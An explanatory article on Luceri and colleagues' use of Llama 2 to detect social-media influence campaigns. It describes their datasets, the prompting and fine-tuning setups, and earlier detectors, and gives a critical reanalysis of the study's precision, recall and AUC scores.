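# Luca Luceri's work on detecting influence campaigns with large language models

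## Influence campaigns and the earlier ways of detecting them

Luca Luceri studies manipulation on social media at the University of Southern California (USC). According to the USC Information Sciences Institute's profile *Luca Luceri*, he is a research assistant professor of computer science, a lead scientist at the institute and a co-principal investigator of INCAS (Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, funds the programme. When DARPA (2021) announced the research teams, analysts were still writing keyword queries by hand and reading hundreds or thousands of documents to find the themes of a foreign campaign. INCAS was meant to give them automatic tools that work across languages and platforms.

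With DARPA funding, Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) studied whether a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, could help detect influence campaigns. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, they described the behaviour of Twitter accounts in sentences so that Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download and run, could process it. They wanted to know whether existing detectors lose accuracy on campaigns that the detectors' makers had never seen, and whether a language model does better, especially when it receives facts about an account's network as well as its posts. The paper won the best-paper award of a workshop at the 2024 Web Conference, according to Chan's *Detecting Influence Campaigns on X with AI and Network Science*.

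### What an influence campaign is

An influence campaign, also called an information operation, is an organised and usually covert effort to shape public opinion. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) uses Facebook's definition of such an operation as a coordinated attempt to manipulate or corrupt public debate in a target audience for a strategic goal. The paper identifies one of the first documented cases in South Korea in 2012. In the best-known case, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, used false American personas to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election.

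The accounts that run a campaign are called its drivers. Some are bots, which post automatically and supply volume at little cost. Others are run by paid staff, called "trolls" in news reports, who can follow events and hold a conversation. Still others are compromised accounts, which are taken over from real people and have a history and followers that a new account lacks. One campaign can mix all three, so a detector that looks only for automation will miss part of it. The distinction between bots and human operators has also become less clear since 2023. For example, in September 2026 The Jerusalem Post described a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots.

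Ordinary people also make detection harder. Drivers want them to reply and to share messages, and many do so without knowing whom they are helping. These organic accounts talk about the same subjects as the drivers, often with the same hashtags, and a useful detector has to avoid flagging them.

### The labelled data

To build or test a detector, researchers need accounts already identified as genuine or as part of a campaign. Most of the identified campaign accounts come from Twitter, now called X. In October 2018 Twitter published the tweets and media of 3,841 accounts that it tied to the Internet Research Agency and 770 that it tentatively placed in Iran. According to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, more than nine million of the ten million tweets came from the Russian accounts. Twitter kept adding to the archive, and by the time of the Llama 2 study the archive held over 141 datasets on operations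 from 21 countries, with tweets from 2008 to 2021.

Twitter never disclosed how it identified the accounts. A detector that scores well on the archive therefore reproduces Twitter's judgments, and may miss what Twitter missed. Twitter also labelled whole accounts, while many detectors classify single posts. As Seckin and colleagues point out, each file holds an account's entire timeline, whether or not a given post served the campaign, so a hijacked account can include years of its original owner's tweets. A model trained on such posts learns to recognise posts from drivers' accounts, which include more than campaign messages.

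The archive contains only drivers, so researchers at Indiana University built a comparison group by searching Twitter for other accounts that had used the same hashtag as a driver on the same day. If a driver posted with #election on 10 September 2019, any other account that did so that day could become a control. The researchers then collected up to 100 of that account's tweets from the same date. Seckin and colleagues later released controls of this kind for 26 campaigns, with over 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts.

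They acknowledge the weaknesses of the data. Drivers who used no hashtags may have no proper match among the controls. Popular hashtags bring in very active accounts, including spammers who coordinate for commercial reasons. A detector that correctly flags these spammers as coordinated is marked wrong because they are labelled as controls. The most awkward problem is that a driver's record can span years while a control's covers a few days, so any feature that grows with the length of the record can separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to influence. A better sample would be hard to collect now because the original archive is no longer public and access to Twitter's data has become too expensive for most researchers.

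A second collection, which the Llama 2 study used for its Russian test, starts from a list of 2,752 account names that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency. The House Intelligence Committee Minority (2017), the Democrats on the panel, released the list around a hearing on 1 November 2017. Many of the names imitated politicians, parties or newspapers. Fox Business' *New Data Shows Russian Ads Targeted Facebook Users by Profile* gives @TheTimesOfLondn as an example. Another 1,100 or so names followed in June 2018, bringing the known total to around 3,800, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Twitter Release Reveals the Kremlin's News Impersonation Game*.

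Addawood, Badawy and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Cues to Deception*, built a dataset from the first list. They found 1,148 of the listed accounts active in 2016, with about 1.2 million tweets, 27% of them in Russian. They compared these with 1.17 million other accounts that had discussed the election, excluding anyone who had retweeted a troll. That exclusion separates the two groups more clearly, but it also removes the organic accounts that would be hardest for a detector to distinguish from drivers.

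### Scoring a detector

Suppose that 100 accounts include 20 drivers, and that a detector flags 25 accounts, of which 15 are drivers. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are drivers, 15 of 25 or 60%. Recall is the share of drivers that the detector flags, 15 of 20 or 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The detector's accuracy, the share of all accounts it sorts correctly, is 85%, because it also gets 70 of the 80 organic accounts right. That is only slightly better than the 80% a detector would reach by flagging nobody.

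F1 depends on which class is the target. With organic accounts as the target, precision is 70 of 75, recall is 70 of 80 and F1 rises to 90%, although the detector and its mistakes are the same. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, is about 78%. A high F1 on its own can therefore mean that a detector is good at recognising the majority class.

Most detectors give each account a score before anyone chooses a cut-off, and the AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well those scores rank drivers above organic accounts. In the example, the 20 drivers and 80 organic accounts can be paired in 1,600 ways. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the driver has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. If the detector in the example gives only a yes or a no, its AUC is 81%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a stricter measure that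 summarises precision over all cut-offs. Guessing gives an AUPRC of only about the base rate, which is the share of drivers among all accounts.

A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of accounts that are drivers. The detector above catches three drivers in four and wrongly flags one organic account in eight. Among 100,000 accounts that include 100 drivers, it would flag 75 drivers and about 12,500 organic accounts. Its recall and AUC would not change, but its precision would drop from 60% to 0.6%. One driver per thousand accounts is roughly the proportion in the 2016 election data of Addawood and colleagues.

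### Three earlier kinds of detector

Addawood and colleagues drew on psychological theories that liars avoid "I" and "me", give fewer specifics and hedge more. They compiled 49 such markers, mostly from existing word lists, and added facts about each account, such as its numbers of followers and retweets. Their better classifier used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It reached an average F1 of 82% and a recall of 88% in tenfold cross-validation, where a model is trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, until each tenth has been used for testing.

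The classifier did better than the theory behind it. The trolls referred to themselves less than other users did, as predicted, but they also hedged less and wrote with less emotion, both contrary to prediction. The most informative features included simple counts of hashtags, retweets and tweets. The linguistic-cues detector seems to have picked up the style of one Russian operation more than deception in general. A campaign in another language, or with a different posting routine, may not share that style. Luceri and colleagues later used this detector as the baseline for Llama 2.

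A second approach used accounts' behaviour instead of their text. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, including Luceri, reasoned in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022) that language models would make fluent text easy to fake, while behaviour would be harder to copy. They recorded what an account did (tweet, retweet, reply to or mention someone, or nothing) and what happened to it (others retweeted it, others replied to or mentioned it, or nothing). This gives 11 possible pairs, excluding the case where nothing happens on either side, and an account's history becomes a sequence of these pairs. A long short-term memory network, a neural network built to process sequences, labelled stretches of up to 200 pairs as troll-like or ordinary. The share of an account's stretches labelled troll-like is its "Troll Score", and accounts above a cut-off are classified as trolls.

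On 342 Russian trolls and 1,981 organic accounts from the 2016 election data, the network classified the stretches with an AUC of about 99%, and the Troll Score classified the accounts with an AUC of about 91%. Without reactions from others, the AUC for stretches fell to about 82% and recall fell to almost zero.

The authors take this as a sign that trolls respond differently to feedback, but their counts suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of it. The trolls in these data mostly did nothing while others retweeted or answered them. At the shortest stretch length, dropping the steps where an account receives a reaction and does nothing cuts the trolls' stretches from 64,984 to 7,709, but the organic accounts' only from 102,101 to 93,721. A much cruder measure of popularity might also have distinguished the two groups.

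Ezzeddine and colleagues also tested the method on the 2020 US election, using 145 drivers from several countries, most of them linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda, and 400 organic accounts. It reached an AUC of 80%. In both tests, detectors that used language did better. The one by Addawood and colleagues reached 99.8% on the 2016 accounts and 98.3% on the 2020 accounts. The argument for using behaviour rather than language therefore depended on a prediction about how language models would change campaign writing, which these results did not yet support.

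The comparison also suggests that a detector's score depends on how it is tested. The linguistic-cues detector had an F1 of 82% in its original test and 98.9% in this one, on the same Russian campaign. This test included only accounts with at least ten actions and ten reactions, and drivers made up about one account in seven, which probably explains much of the difference.

That entry rule also creates the main gap in the action-sequence method, which can't assess quiet accounts or those that nobody answers. The method also had trouble with the small group of trolls that mainly replied to and mentioned other people. In that group, 60% had a Troll Score below 0.8, compared with about 20% in the other groups.

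Luceri's third line of work gave up on judging accounts one at a time. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, started from the premise that people who act independently seldom behave alike in detail. They compared accounts on five behaviours:

- retweeting the same tweets
- sharing the same links
- using the same sequence of hashtags
- retweeting the same users very quickly
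- posting text with closely similar content

For the first four behaviours, they described each account by the items it had shared, giving rare items more weight than popular ones, and computed how similar each pair of accounts was. For the fifth, they compared the text of the tweets, using a multilingual language model that turns sentences into numbers. They then linked similar accounts to form a network for each behaviour.

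Earlier researchers had kept only the strongest links in such networks and flagged the accounts that stayed connected. This worked poorly on 49 million tweets about campaigns from six countries. With the cut-offs from earlier papers, the average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the behaviour, and tuning raised the range only to between 0.52 and 0.72. Luceri and colleagues instead ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts linked to many other well-connected accounts. Keeping only the strongest links can miss a driver that slightly resembles hundreds of accounts but closely resembles none.

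Precision rose by an average of 0.42, with recall about the same. Chan and the paper's conclusion both express this as 42%, but the gain is 42 percentage points, which is considerably more than a 42% improvement on a low starting value. The figure also compares the two methods at their best, because the researchers used the labels to tune both for precision. Someone looking for an unknown campaign has no labels, so for that case the researchers suggest a cautious cut-off that keeps precision above 99% with an average AUC above 70%. If that AUC describes the yes-or-no decision, recall would be only around 40%.

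No single behaviour was enough to identify the drivers in every country. The fast-retweet network, for example, contained 71% of the Cuban drivers but only 11% of those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers therefore fused the five networks, linking two accounts if any of the five behaviours linked them. The fused network contained between 84% and 97% of the drivers in each country, and ranking accounts by their centrality in it gave an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76.

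They got better results when labels were available. They converted each account's position in the fused network into a list of 128 numbers and used these to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reached an average AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. When they pooled all the campaigns, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.70.

A network detector of this kind needs many accounts that behave alike, so it will overlook a driver who works alone or shares little with the others. It may also flag people who coordinate openly, such as activists or fans. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, had already found that classifiers built on coordination networks did worse on legitimate community activity and on campaigns absent from their training data. The comparison with the Indiana controls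 is also uncertain, because an account with years of tweets has more chances to match other accounts than one with a few days' worth. Some of the drivers' centrality may therefore come from how the data were gathered.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

All three detectors depend on features that a researcher chose in advance. A language model can take the raw text instead, and there are two main ways to use one. One is prompting, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The user writes an instruction, and the model answers using what it learned in training. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the tweet in question, while a few-shot prompt also includes a handful of tweets with the correct answers.

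Fine-tuning continues the model's training on many labelled examples and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the labels better. To save computing power, engineers often adjust only a small part of the weights, as Luceri and colleagues did with Llama 2. Fine-tuning requires an archive of labelled data, whereas prompting can start without one. For Llama 2, the archive consisted of Twitter's labels, the Indiana controls and the Russian troll data, along with any biases in them.

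## How the method turns posts and accounts into text

Luceri and colleagues used Llama 2 for two tasks. In the first, the model takes one tweet and classifies whether it belongs to an influence campaign. In the second, it takes a description of an account and classifies whether the account is a driver. The model outputs "True" or "False" in both tasks.

Luceri and his colleagues chose Llama 2, an open model, because they could run it on their own machines without sending the tweets to an outside company. They also expected this to make it harder for campaign operators to study the detector and learn to evade it. That second benefit is limited because the operators can also download Llama 2 and practice evading it, and only the fine-tuned version can stay private.

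Luceri and colleagues posted a preprint of *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns on Social Media* on 14 November 2023. The published version (Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara, 2024) appeared on 13 May 2024 in the companion proceedings of the ACM Web Conference. Chan reports that it won the best-paper award at BeyondFacts'24, a workshop on computational methods for analysing online discourse.

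### Classifying single tweets

The researchers wrote four zero-shot prompts. Prompt 1 is a single instruction: "Determine if the following tweet is part of an influence campaign." Prompt 3 is the same but uses the term "InfoOps" (information operations) campaign. Prompts 2 and 4 add a definition from ChatGPT before these instructions. All four prompts ask for a one-word answer, which the researchers enforced with Guidance, a Microsoft library that can restrict a model's output to permitted words.

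The prompts use two names, each with and without a definition, but the two definitions differ in substance. The definition in Prompt 2 covers any organised effort to sway opinion, whether the information is true or false, and lists supporting a political candidate as one possible aim. The definition in Prompt 4 requires false or misleading information, and its examples include identity theft, malware and companies managing their reputations. If the two prompts produce different scores, either the name or the definition could be the reason.

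Both definitions also depend on coordination, which is rarely visible in a single tweet. A paid driver and a sincere supporter can praise the same candidate in the same words, so the model's label is a guess based on subject and tone.

Language is another difficulty, because a zero-shot prompt relies entirely on what the model has already learned. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that 89.7% of the model's training text was English, 0.13% Spanish and 0.13% Russian. Arabic is not on their list, which includes languages with shares as small as 0.005%. They warned that the model may not be suitable for languages other than English. Three of the four campaigns in the study came from countries where the main language is Spanish or Arabic.

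For the few-shot prompt, the researchers added two labelled tweets, one from a driver and one from an organic account. In the printed example, the driver's tweet accuses Qatar of funding terrorism, and the organic one is about an American flag with an eagle. The researchers picked the examples by hand and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. The pair also shows the wrong contrast, because the hard task is to tell a driver's political tweet from an organic one on the same subject, and a tweet about a patriotic picture doesn't help the model do that.

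Fine-tuning replaces the two examples with about 37,000 to 74,000 tweets per campaign. Each training record contains the instruction, the tweet as input and the correct answer as label. For the tweet about Qatar, the label would be "True". The researchers trained the model on these records with LLaMA Factory, an open-source toolkit.

### Describing an account in sentences

A description of an account can be much longer than a tweet, and a language model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Luceri and colleagues give the limit of the standard Llama 2 as 8,000 tokens, but according to Touvron and colleagues it is about 4,000. For the account task, Luceri's team switched to LLaMA-2-7B-32K, a version which has seven billion weights and can read 32,000 tokens. Together AI made it by rescaling the values that mark each token's position and then training the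 model on another 1.5 billion tokens (*Preparing for the era of 32K context*, 2023).

The researchers built four models, each using a different kind of information about an account, and a fifth that combines them. For example, an invented account, number 412, has ten tweets. Four are retweets: two of account 88, one of account 203 and one of account 517. Two other accounts have retweeted account 412.

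The interaction model uses the retweet network, in which a link runs from one account to another if the first has retweeted the second at least once. For account 412 the model would read:

> User 412 is connected to 88, 203, 517

The second retweet of account 88 leaves no trace in this sentence, and neither do the two accounts that retweeted account 412.

Luceri and colleagues took the idea of writing a network as sentences from *Language is All a Graph Needs* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Ye and colleagues described each item in a network by listing its neighbours up to three links away, and fine-tuned a language model on the descriptions. On three collections of linked scientific papers, the model did better than graph neural networks, which are built to process networks directly. It had more information than Luceri's model, because the sentences could include facts about the neighbours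 and the paths between them, and each item had its own token carrying numerical information about its content.

The sentence about account 412 identifies its neighbours only by label. If account 88 keeps the same label in the training and test data, the model can learn that accounts that retweet it tend to be drivers. If the labels change, the sentence conveys little more than the number of neighbours.

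In a later paper, *Network-informed Prompt Engineering against Organized Astroturf Campaigns under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2025), Kanakaris, Ahmed and colleagues, including Luceri and Ferrara, wrote networks down differently. They used strings such as "(2->1), (3->1), (4->3)" to describe how a single tweet spread, with each arrow pointing from a retweet to the post it repeated. They gave these strings to a language model without fine-tuning it.

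*LMBot*, another study that Luceri and colleagues cite as a precedent, kept the network out of the text. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote each account's profile and tweets as one sequence of text, and trained a language model to imitate the predictions of a graph neural network that examined the connections between accounts. Once trained, the language model needed no network data. They estimated that it could assess 20 new accounts in about 60 milliseconds, whereas fetching those accounts' neighbours from Twitter for a graph neural network could take about 400 seconds. The interaction model doesn't require a graph neural network, but it still needs retweet data for every account it assesses.

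The centrality model replaces the list of neighbours with three measures of an account's position in the retweet network. *Centrality Measures* (Singh, 2020) defines all three. Degree centrality is the number of an account's links, usually divided by the number of other accounts. Account 412 has three outgoing and two incoming links, so in a network of 2,501 accounts its degree centrality is 5/2,500, or 0.002.

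Eigenvector centrality also takes into account how central the neighbours are:

x(i) = (1/λ) × the sum of x(j) over all neighbours j of account i

Here λ is a constant that depends on the network (the largest eigenvalue of its table of links).

PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, takes the direction of links into account:

PR(i) = α × the sum of PR(j)/D(j) over all accounts j that link to i, plus β

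D(j) is the number of links going out from account j, and α and β are constants. Each account divides its score among the accounts it has retweeted, so a retweet from someone who rarely retweets others counts for more. Account 412's PageRank depends on the two accounts that retweeted it, and not directly on accounts 88, 203 and 517. With invented values for the last two measures, the model would read:

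> User 412 has a degree centrality of 0.002, an eigenvector centrality of 0.0031, and a PageRank centrality of 0.0006

Llama 2 splits every number into single digits, so it receives 0.0031 as a string of characters, where a conventional classifier would receive a quantity. It has to learn from the training records which strings stand for larger values. PageRank values may also shift in scale between training and testing, because they tend to shrink as a network grows. The researchers built the training network from the training tweets only, but the test network from all the retweets they had.

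Luceri's earlier coordination detector also used eigenvector centrality, but in a network that linked accounts with similar behaviour, so a central account was one that resembled many others. In a retweet network, a central account may simply be popular, like that of a newspaper or a politician.

For the metadata model, the researchers collected the hashtags, links and mentions in an account's tweets and removed duplicates. They kept only the last part of Twitter and Telegram links, and only the site name of all other links. Account 412 might become:

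> The user has the following metadata: #vote, #economy, Ab12, dailynews.example, @cityhall

"Ab12" is the end of a shortened Twitter link. It doesn't show where the link leads, so it can help only if the same short link appears in other accounts' tweets. The site name is more useful, for instance if a campaign keeps promoting its own news site. Because the researchers removed duplicates, a hashtag that an account used fifty times counts the same as one it used once.

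Cai and colleagues had treated hashtags, mentions and links as noise and replaced each one with a generic placeholder. That is reasonable for detecting bots of all kinds, but an influence campaign spreads particular messages, so the hashtags and sites it uses most help identify it. They may also be specific to that campaign, in which case a model that has learned them could be of little use against the next one.

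The content model builds on the tweet task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 90% of the training tweets and kept 10% for validation. They then scored each account by averaging the model's outputs for its tweets, counting "True" as 1 and "False" as 0. If the model labels seven of account 412's ten tweets "True", the account's content score is 0.7.

Whether 0.7 is enough to label account 412 a driver depends on a threshold, which the researchers set to give the highest AUC on the validation tweets. For a yes-or-no decision, the AUC is the average of the share of drivers that the detector flags and the share of organic accounts that it doesn't flag. Suppose that a threshold of 0.5 flags 80% of drivers and leaves 90% of organic accounts unflagged, while a threshold of 0.8 flags 60% and leaves 98% unflagged. The AUCs are 85% and 79%, so the researchers would use 0.5, and the detector would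 label account 412 a driver.

This rule doesn't account for how rare drivers are. The study's Russian test had 200 drivers and 10,000 organic accounts. With those numbers, the lower threshold would flag 160 drivers and 1,000 organic accounts, a precision of 14%. The higher threshold would flag 120 drivers and 200 organic accounts, a precision of 38%.

The validation data are also sparse. If the content model used the same tweets as the tweet task, the 10% set aside for validation would contain only 0.7 to 2 tweets per account on average, compared with 9 to 30 in the test sets. Many validation scores would then be exactly 0 or 1, making them a poor guide for setting the threshold for accounts with ten or more tweets.

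For account 412, the combined model's input would be the three descriptions above, one after another, followed by the content score of 0.7. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these longer descriptions. The training accounts need content scores too. If those scores come from a model that was trained on the same accounts' tweets and labels, they will be more accurate than the scores for new accounts, and the combined model could learn to rely too much on the content score.

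### The four campaigns and the samples

Luceri and colleagues tested the method on campaigns from Russia, Ecuador and Venezuela, and a fourth from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They grouped those two countries because Twitter's reports and earlier research had traced most of the activity to a joint operation aimed at Iran and Qatar. The Russian data come from Addawood and colleagues, and the rest from Twitter's archive and the Indiana controls.

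For each campaign, Luceri and his colleagues calculated a median date between the first and last tweets. They put tweets up to that date in the training set and later ones in the test set. They also removed from the test set any account that was already in the training set, so the model could not score well by remembering individual accounts. Because drivers that were active throughout a campaign are more likely to be in the training set, this removal leaves the test set with a larger share of drivers that started late.

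To limit computing, the researchers kept at most 100 random tweets per account, and at most ten for the tweet task. But their own counts for the Ecuador and Venezuela tweet data exceed the limit of ten, averaging between 16 and 31 tweets per account, depending on the set and the type of account.

The numbers of accounts are as follows, with the share of drivers recalculated:

| Campaign | Training: drivers / organic | Test: drivers / organic | Drivers as share of all accounts | Share printed in the paper |
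|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 200 / 10,000 | 200 / 10,000 | 2.0% | 2% |
| Egypt and UAE | 1,000 / 4,000 | 625 / 2,500 | 20.0% | 20% |
| Ecuador | 325 / 1,625 | 250 / 1,250 | 16.7% | 20% |
| Venezuela | 500 / 2,500 | 325 / 1,625 | 16.7% | 25% |

The printed percentages mix two definitions. The 20% for Egypt and the UAE is the share of drivers among all accounts, while the 20% for Ecuador is the ratio of drivers to organic accounts. The 25% for Venezuela fits neither definition.

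The ratios of drivers to organic accounts (1 to 50, 1 to 4 and 1 to 5) are round numbers, so they probably reflect the researchers' choices more than the real mix of accounts on Twitter. Even in the Russian sample, where drivers are rarest, their share is much larger than in the full 2016 election data.

The researchers wanted to know how well detectors work on unseen campaigns, but they never trained a model on one country's campaign and tested it on another's. They tested each fine-tuned model on new accounts and later tweets from a campaign whose first half was in the training data, often with the same targets, slogans and websites. Only the zero-shot tests involved no training on the same campaign.

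## What the experiment found and how to read its scores

### Single tweets

Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 could not tell drivers' tweets from organic ones. Luceri and colleagues published the following scores for the tweet task, in per cent, averaged over the four campaigns. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations between campaigns.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
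| Zero-shot, "influence campaign" (Prompt 1) | 16.6 | 55.8 | 23.0 | 49.2 ± 7.1 |
| The same with a definition (Prompt 2) | 14.2 | 95.6 | 23.9 | 49.7 ± 0.5 |
| Zero-shot, "InfoOps" (Prompt 3) | 13.6 | 35.9 | 18.1 | 46.8 ± 4.4 |
| The same with a definition (Prompt 4) | 9.9 | 98.8 | 17.1 | 49.9 ± 0.2 |
| Few-shot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.7 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 69.6 ± 9.7 |
| Linguistic-cues detector | 91.2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 69.2 ± 12.7 |

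None of the four zero-shot prompts did better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 50%. The two prompts with definitions had very high recall only because the model answered "True" to almost everything. Prompt 2's recall of 95.6% and yes-or-no AUC of 49.7% mean that the model also flagged about 96% of the organic tweets. Both definitions cover a wide range of persuasion, so the model may have applied them to any tweet that expressed an opinion.

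In these rows, the 9.9% precision for Prompt 4 looks wrong. A model that flags nearly every tweet has a precision close to the share of driver tweets, which averages 14.4% over the four test sets. Prompt 2's precision of 14.2% fits, but 9.9% is too low and may be an average over fewer than four campaigns.

With two labelled examples in the prompt, the model did the opposite and answered "False" almost every time. Luceri and colleagues suspect that their hand-picked examples caused this. The order of the examples may also have contributed, because the organic example comes second in the printed prompt. That makes "False" the last answer before the new tweet, and the model may have repeated it.

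Fine-tuning greatly improved the model, which now caught 47% of driver tweets and raised its AUC to 69.6%. Luceri and colleagues describe this as superior to the linguistic-cues detector, but the lead is 0.4 percentage points and both methods' scores vary by about ten points from campaign to campaign, so the two are effectively tied on AUC. The older detector seems far ahead on F1, at 94% against 47%, but most of that gap probably comes from an error in how the scores were labelled, as the account results make clearer.

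### Accounts

The models for classifying accounts differed much more from each other:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 85.9 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 91.2 ± 12.7 |
| Content | 94.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 76.4 ± 12.0 |
| Interactions | 41.1 | 53.8 | 41.7 | 69.2 ± 13.3 |
| Centrality | 46.9 | 48.0 | 43.5 | 69.2 ± 13.4 |
| Linguistic-cues detector | 89.4 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 67.6 ± 13.8 |

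By AUC, the best model used only an account's hashtags, mentions and links, but it did poorly on one campaign. AUC cannot exceed 100%, so a spread of 12.7 points around the model's average of 91.2% is possible only if its AUC was far lower on one campaign than on the others. The figures fit an AUC in the high nineties on three campaigns and around 70% on the fourth. The 24-point spread in recall likewise implies that the model caught fewer than half of the drivers in its worst campaign.

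Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few of Twitter's campaigns because they lacked the computing power for more. They argue that the results are robust because the four campaigns are diverse, but the bad result on one of the four suggests otherwise. They also think that more tweets per account might raise the scores, and they propose trying larger models.

The content model came second. According to Luceri and colleagues, it beat or roughly matched the linguistic-cues detector in each campaign. The two network models never clearly beat that detector. Their recall varied by 34 and 36 points, perhaps because campaigns differ in how much they retweet. An account that never retweets has no list of neighbours for the interaction model to use. In the files that Seckin and colleagues released, retweets make up 83% of the posts by Ecuadorian drivers but 0.1% of those in one of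 the two Venezuelan campaigns.

The most surprising result is that the combined model, which received all four kinds of information, generally did worse than the models that received only one. Luceri and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing one input at a time to see how much it mattered, and found about the same performance whichever input they left out. This was true even for the metadata, which on its own gave the best AUC, so the combined model was apparently making little use of it.

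Luceri and colleagues suggest that the inputs interfere with each other, and leave the cause to further research. Too much reliance on the content score could be part of the problem, but it can't be all of it, since removing that score didn't help either. A few thousand training accounts may also have been too few for the model to learn which parts of a long description matter.

This result is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which attributes superior performance to a method that "incorporates both user metadata and network structures." The abstract of the version that Luceri and colleagues published in 2024 makes the same claim. In the experiments, network information alone gave results close to the older detector's, and adding it to the metadata did not help. The preprint's introduction is more accurate. It describes the language models as comparable and often superior to earlier methods,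 and reports that combining inputs lowered performance.

### Which class the scores describe

The linguistic-cues detector's precision and recall are inconsistent with its AUC. The following calculations are not in the study, but they use only its published scores and sample sizes.

If the detector's precision of 89.4% and recall of 96.7% describe drivers, its false-positive rate, the share of organic accounts it wrongly flags, would be 2.9% in the test sample for Egypt and the UAE. That sample has the highest proportion of drivers, with four organic accounts for each one. At that recall and precision, the detector would flag 96.7 of every 100 drivers and 11.4 of the corresponding 400 organic accounts.

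These two rates set a minimum for the AUC. Whenever a driver is above the detector's cut-off and an organic account is below it, the driver ranks higher. Therefore:

AUC ≥ recall × (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.967 × 0.971 = 0.94

The published AUC is 67.6%, but the average precision and recall would require an average AUC of at least 92%, however much the scores varied between campaigns. The content model has the same problem, with a published AUC of 76.4% when its average precision and recall would require at least 90%.

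The most likely explanation is that the precision and recall in these two rows describe organic accounts. The linguistic-cues detector would then leave 96.7% of organic accounts unflagged. If the AUC was calculated from yes-or-no answers, the detector would also catch about 38% of drivers. At those rates, its precision for organic accounts would average about 91% over the four test sets, close to the published 89.4%. The same calculation for the content model gives 93%, compared with the published 94.7%.

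The other three rows can't be scores for organic accounts, but they make sense as scores for drivers. Organic accounts make up 86% of the test accounts on average, so a detector that labels every account organic has an organic precision of 86%, and any detector that does better than guessing must exceed that. The centrality and interaction models have precisions of only 47% and 41%, although their AUCs are well above the level of guessing. The metadata model has an AUC of 91%, but its precision of 85.9% would also be no better than guessing if it described organic accounts.

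This kind of mix-up is easy to make because many scoring programs treat whichever class is labeled "True" or 1 as the target. In the datasets of Seckin and colleagues, the "is_control" column is "True" for organic accounts. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) also labeled organic accounts 1 and drivers 0 in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*. Still, the mix-up is an inference from averages, and an error in the AUC column could also produce the conflict.

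If the inference is right, the F1 scores in the two tables are not comparable from row to row. The content model's 92.9% does not mean it finds drivers better than the metadata model, which scored 84.7%. As a score for organic accounts, 92.9% is also unimpressive, because a detector that flagged nobody would average 92.4% on these test sets. AUC is the safer guide because it treats the two classes alike, so swapping their labels and reversing the ranking leaves it unchanged.

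The AUC also makes it possible to put all five models on the same footing, provided that Luceri and colleagues calculated it from yes-or-no answers. They probably did, since they chose the content model's threshold by maximising the AUC, and a threshold affects the AUC only after it has turned the scores into such answers. The recalculated rates are:

| Model | Drivers caught | Organic accounts wrongly flagged |
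|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 85% | 2.5% |
| Content | 61% | 7.9% |
| Interactions | 54% | 15.5% |
| Centrality | 48% | 9.6% |
| Linguistic-cues detector | 38% | 3.3% |

The metadata model finds the most drivers and raises the fewest false alarms. The content model finds many more drivers than the linguistic-cues detector but also raises more than twice as many false alarms, so the choice between them depends on whether missed drivers or false alarms matter more.

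The same correction removes most of the older detector's lead on single tweets. The older detector would catch 41% of driver tweets and wrongly flag 2.6% of organic ones, while the fine-tuned model catches 47% and wrongly flags 7.7%. With five organic tweets for every driver tweet, the F1 score for drivers would be about 53% for the older detector and 51% for the fine-tuned model.

### Flagging accounts when drivers are rare

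In most of the study's test samples, about one account in five or six was a driver. Drivers are much rarer on a real platform, so the metadata model's seemingly low error rates could still produce far more false flags than correct ones. Among 1,000,000 accounts that included 1,000 drivers, the model would catch about 850 drivers and miss about 150. It would also wrongly flag about 25,000 of the 999,000 organic accounts (2.5%).

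Only about 3% of the flagged accounts would be drivers. For that share to reach half with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to less than 0.1%, about a thirtieth of its current level. A stricter cut-off might achieve some of that reduction, but it would lower recall. The model outputs only "True" or "False", so its users would first have to extract the probability it assigns to each answer.

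This problem does not show up in the AUC, which does not depend on how rare drivers are. Liu and colleagues added AUPRC to their tests for that reason. For example, when they tried zero-shot prompting on a Chinese campaign in which about 2% of accounts were drivers, the AUC was 91% but the precision was only 12%. Luceri and colleagues did not publish AUPRC scores.

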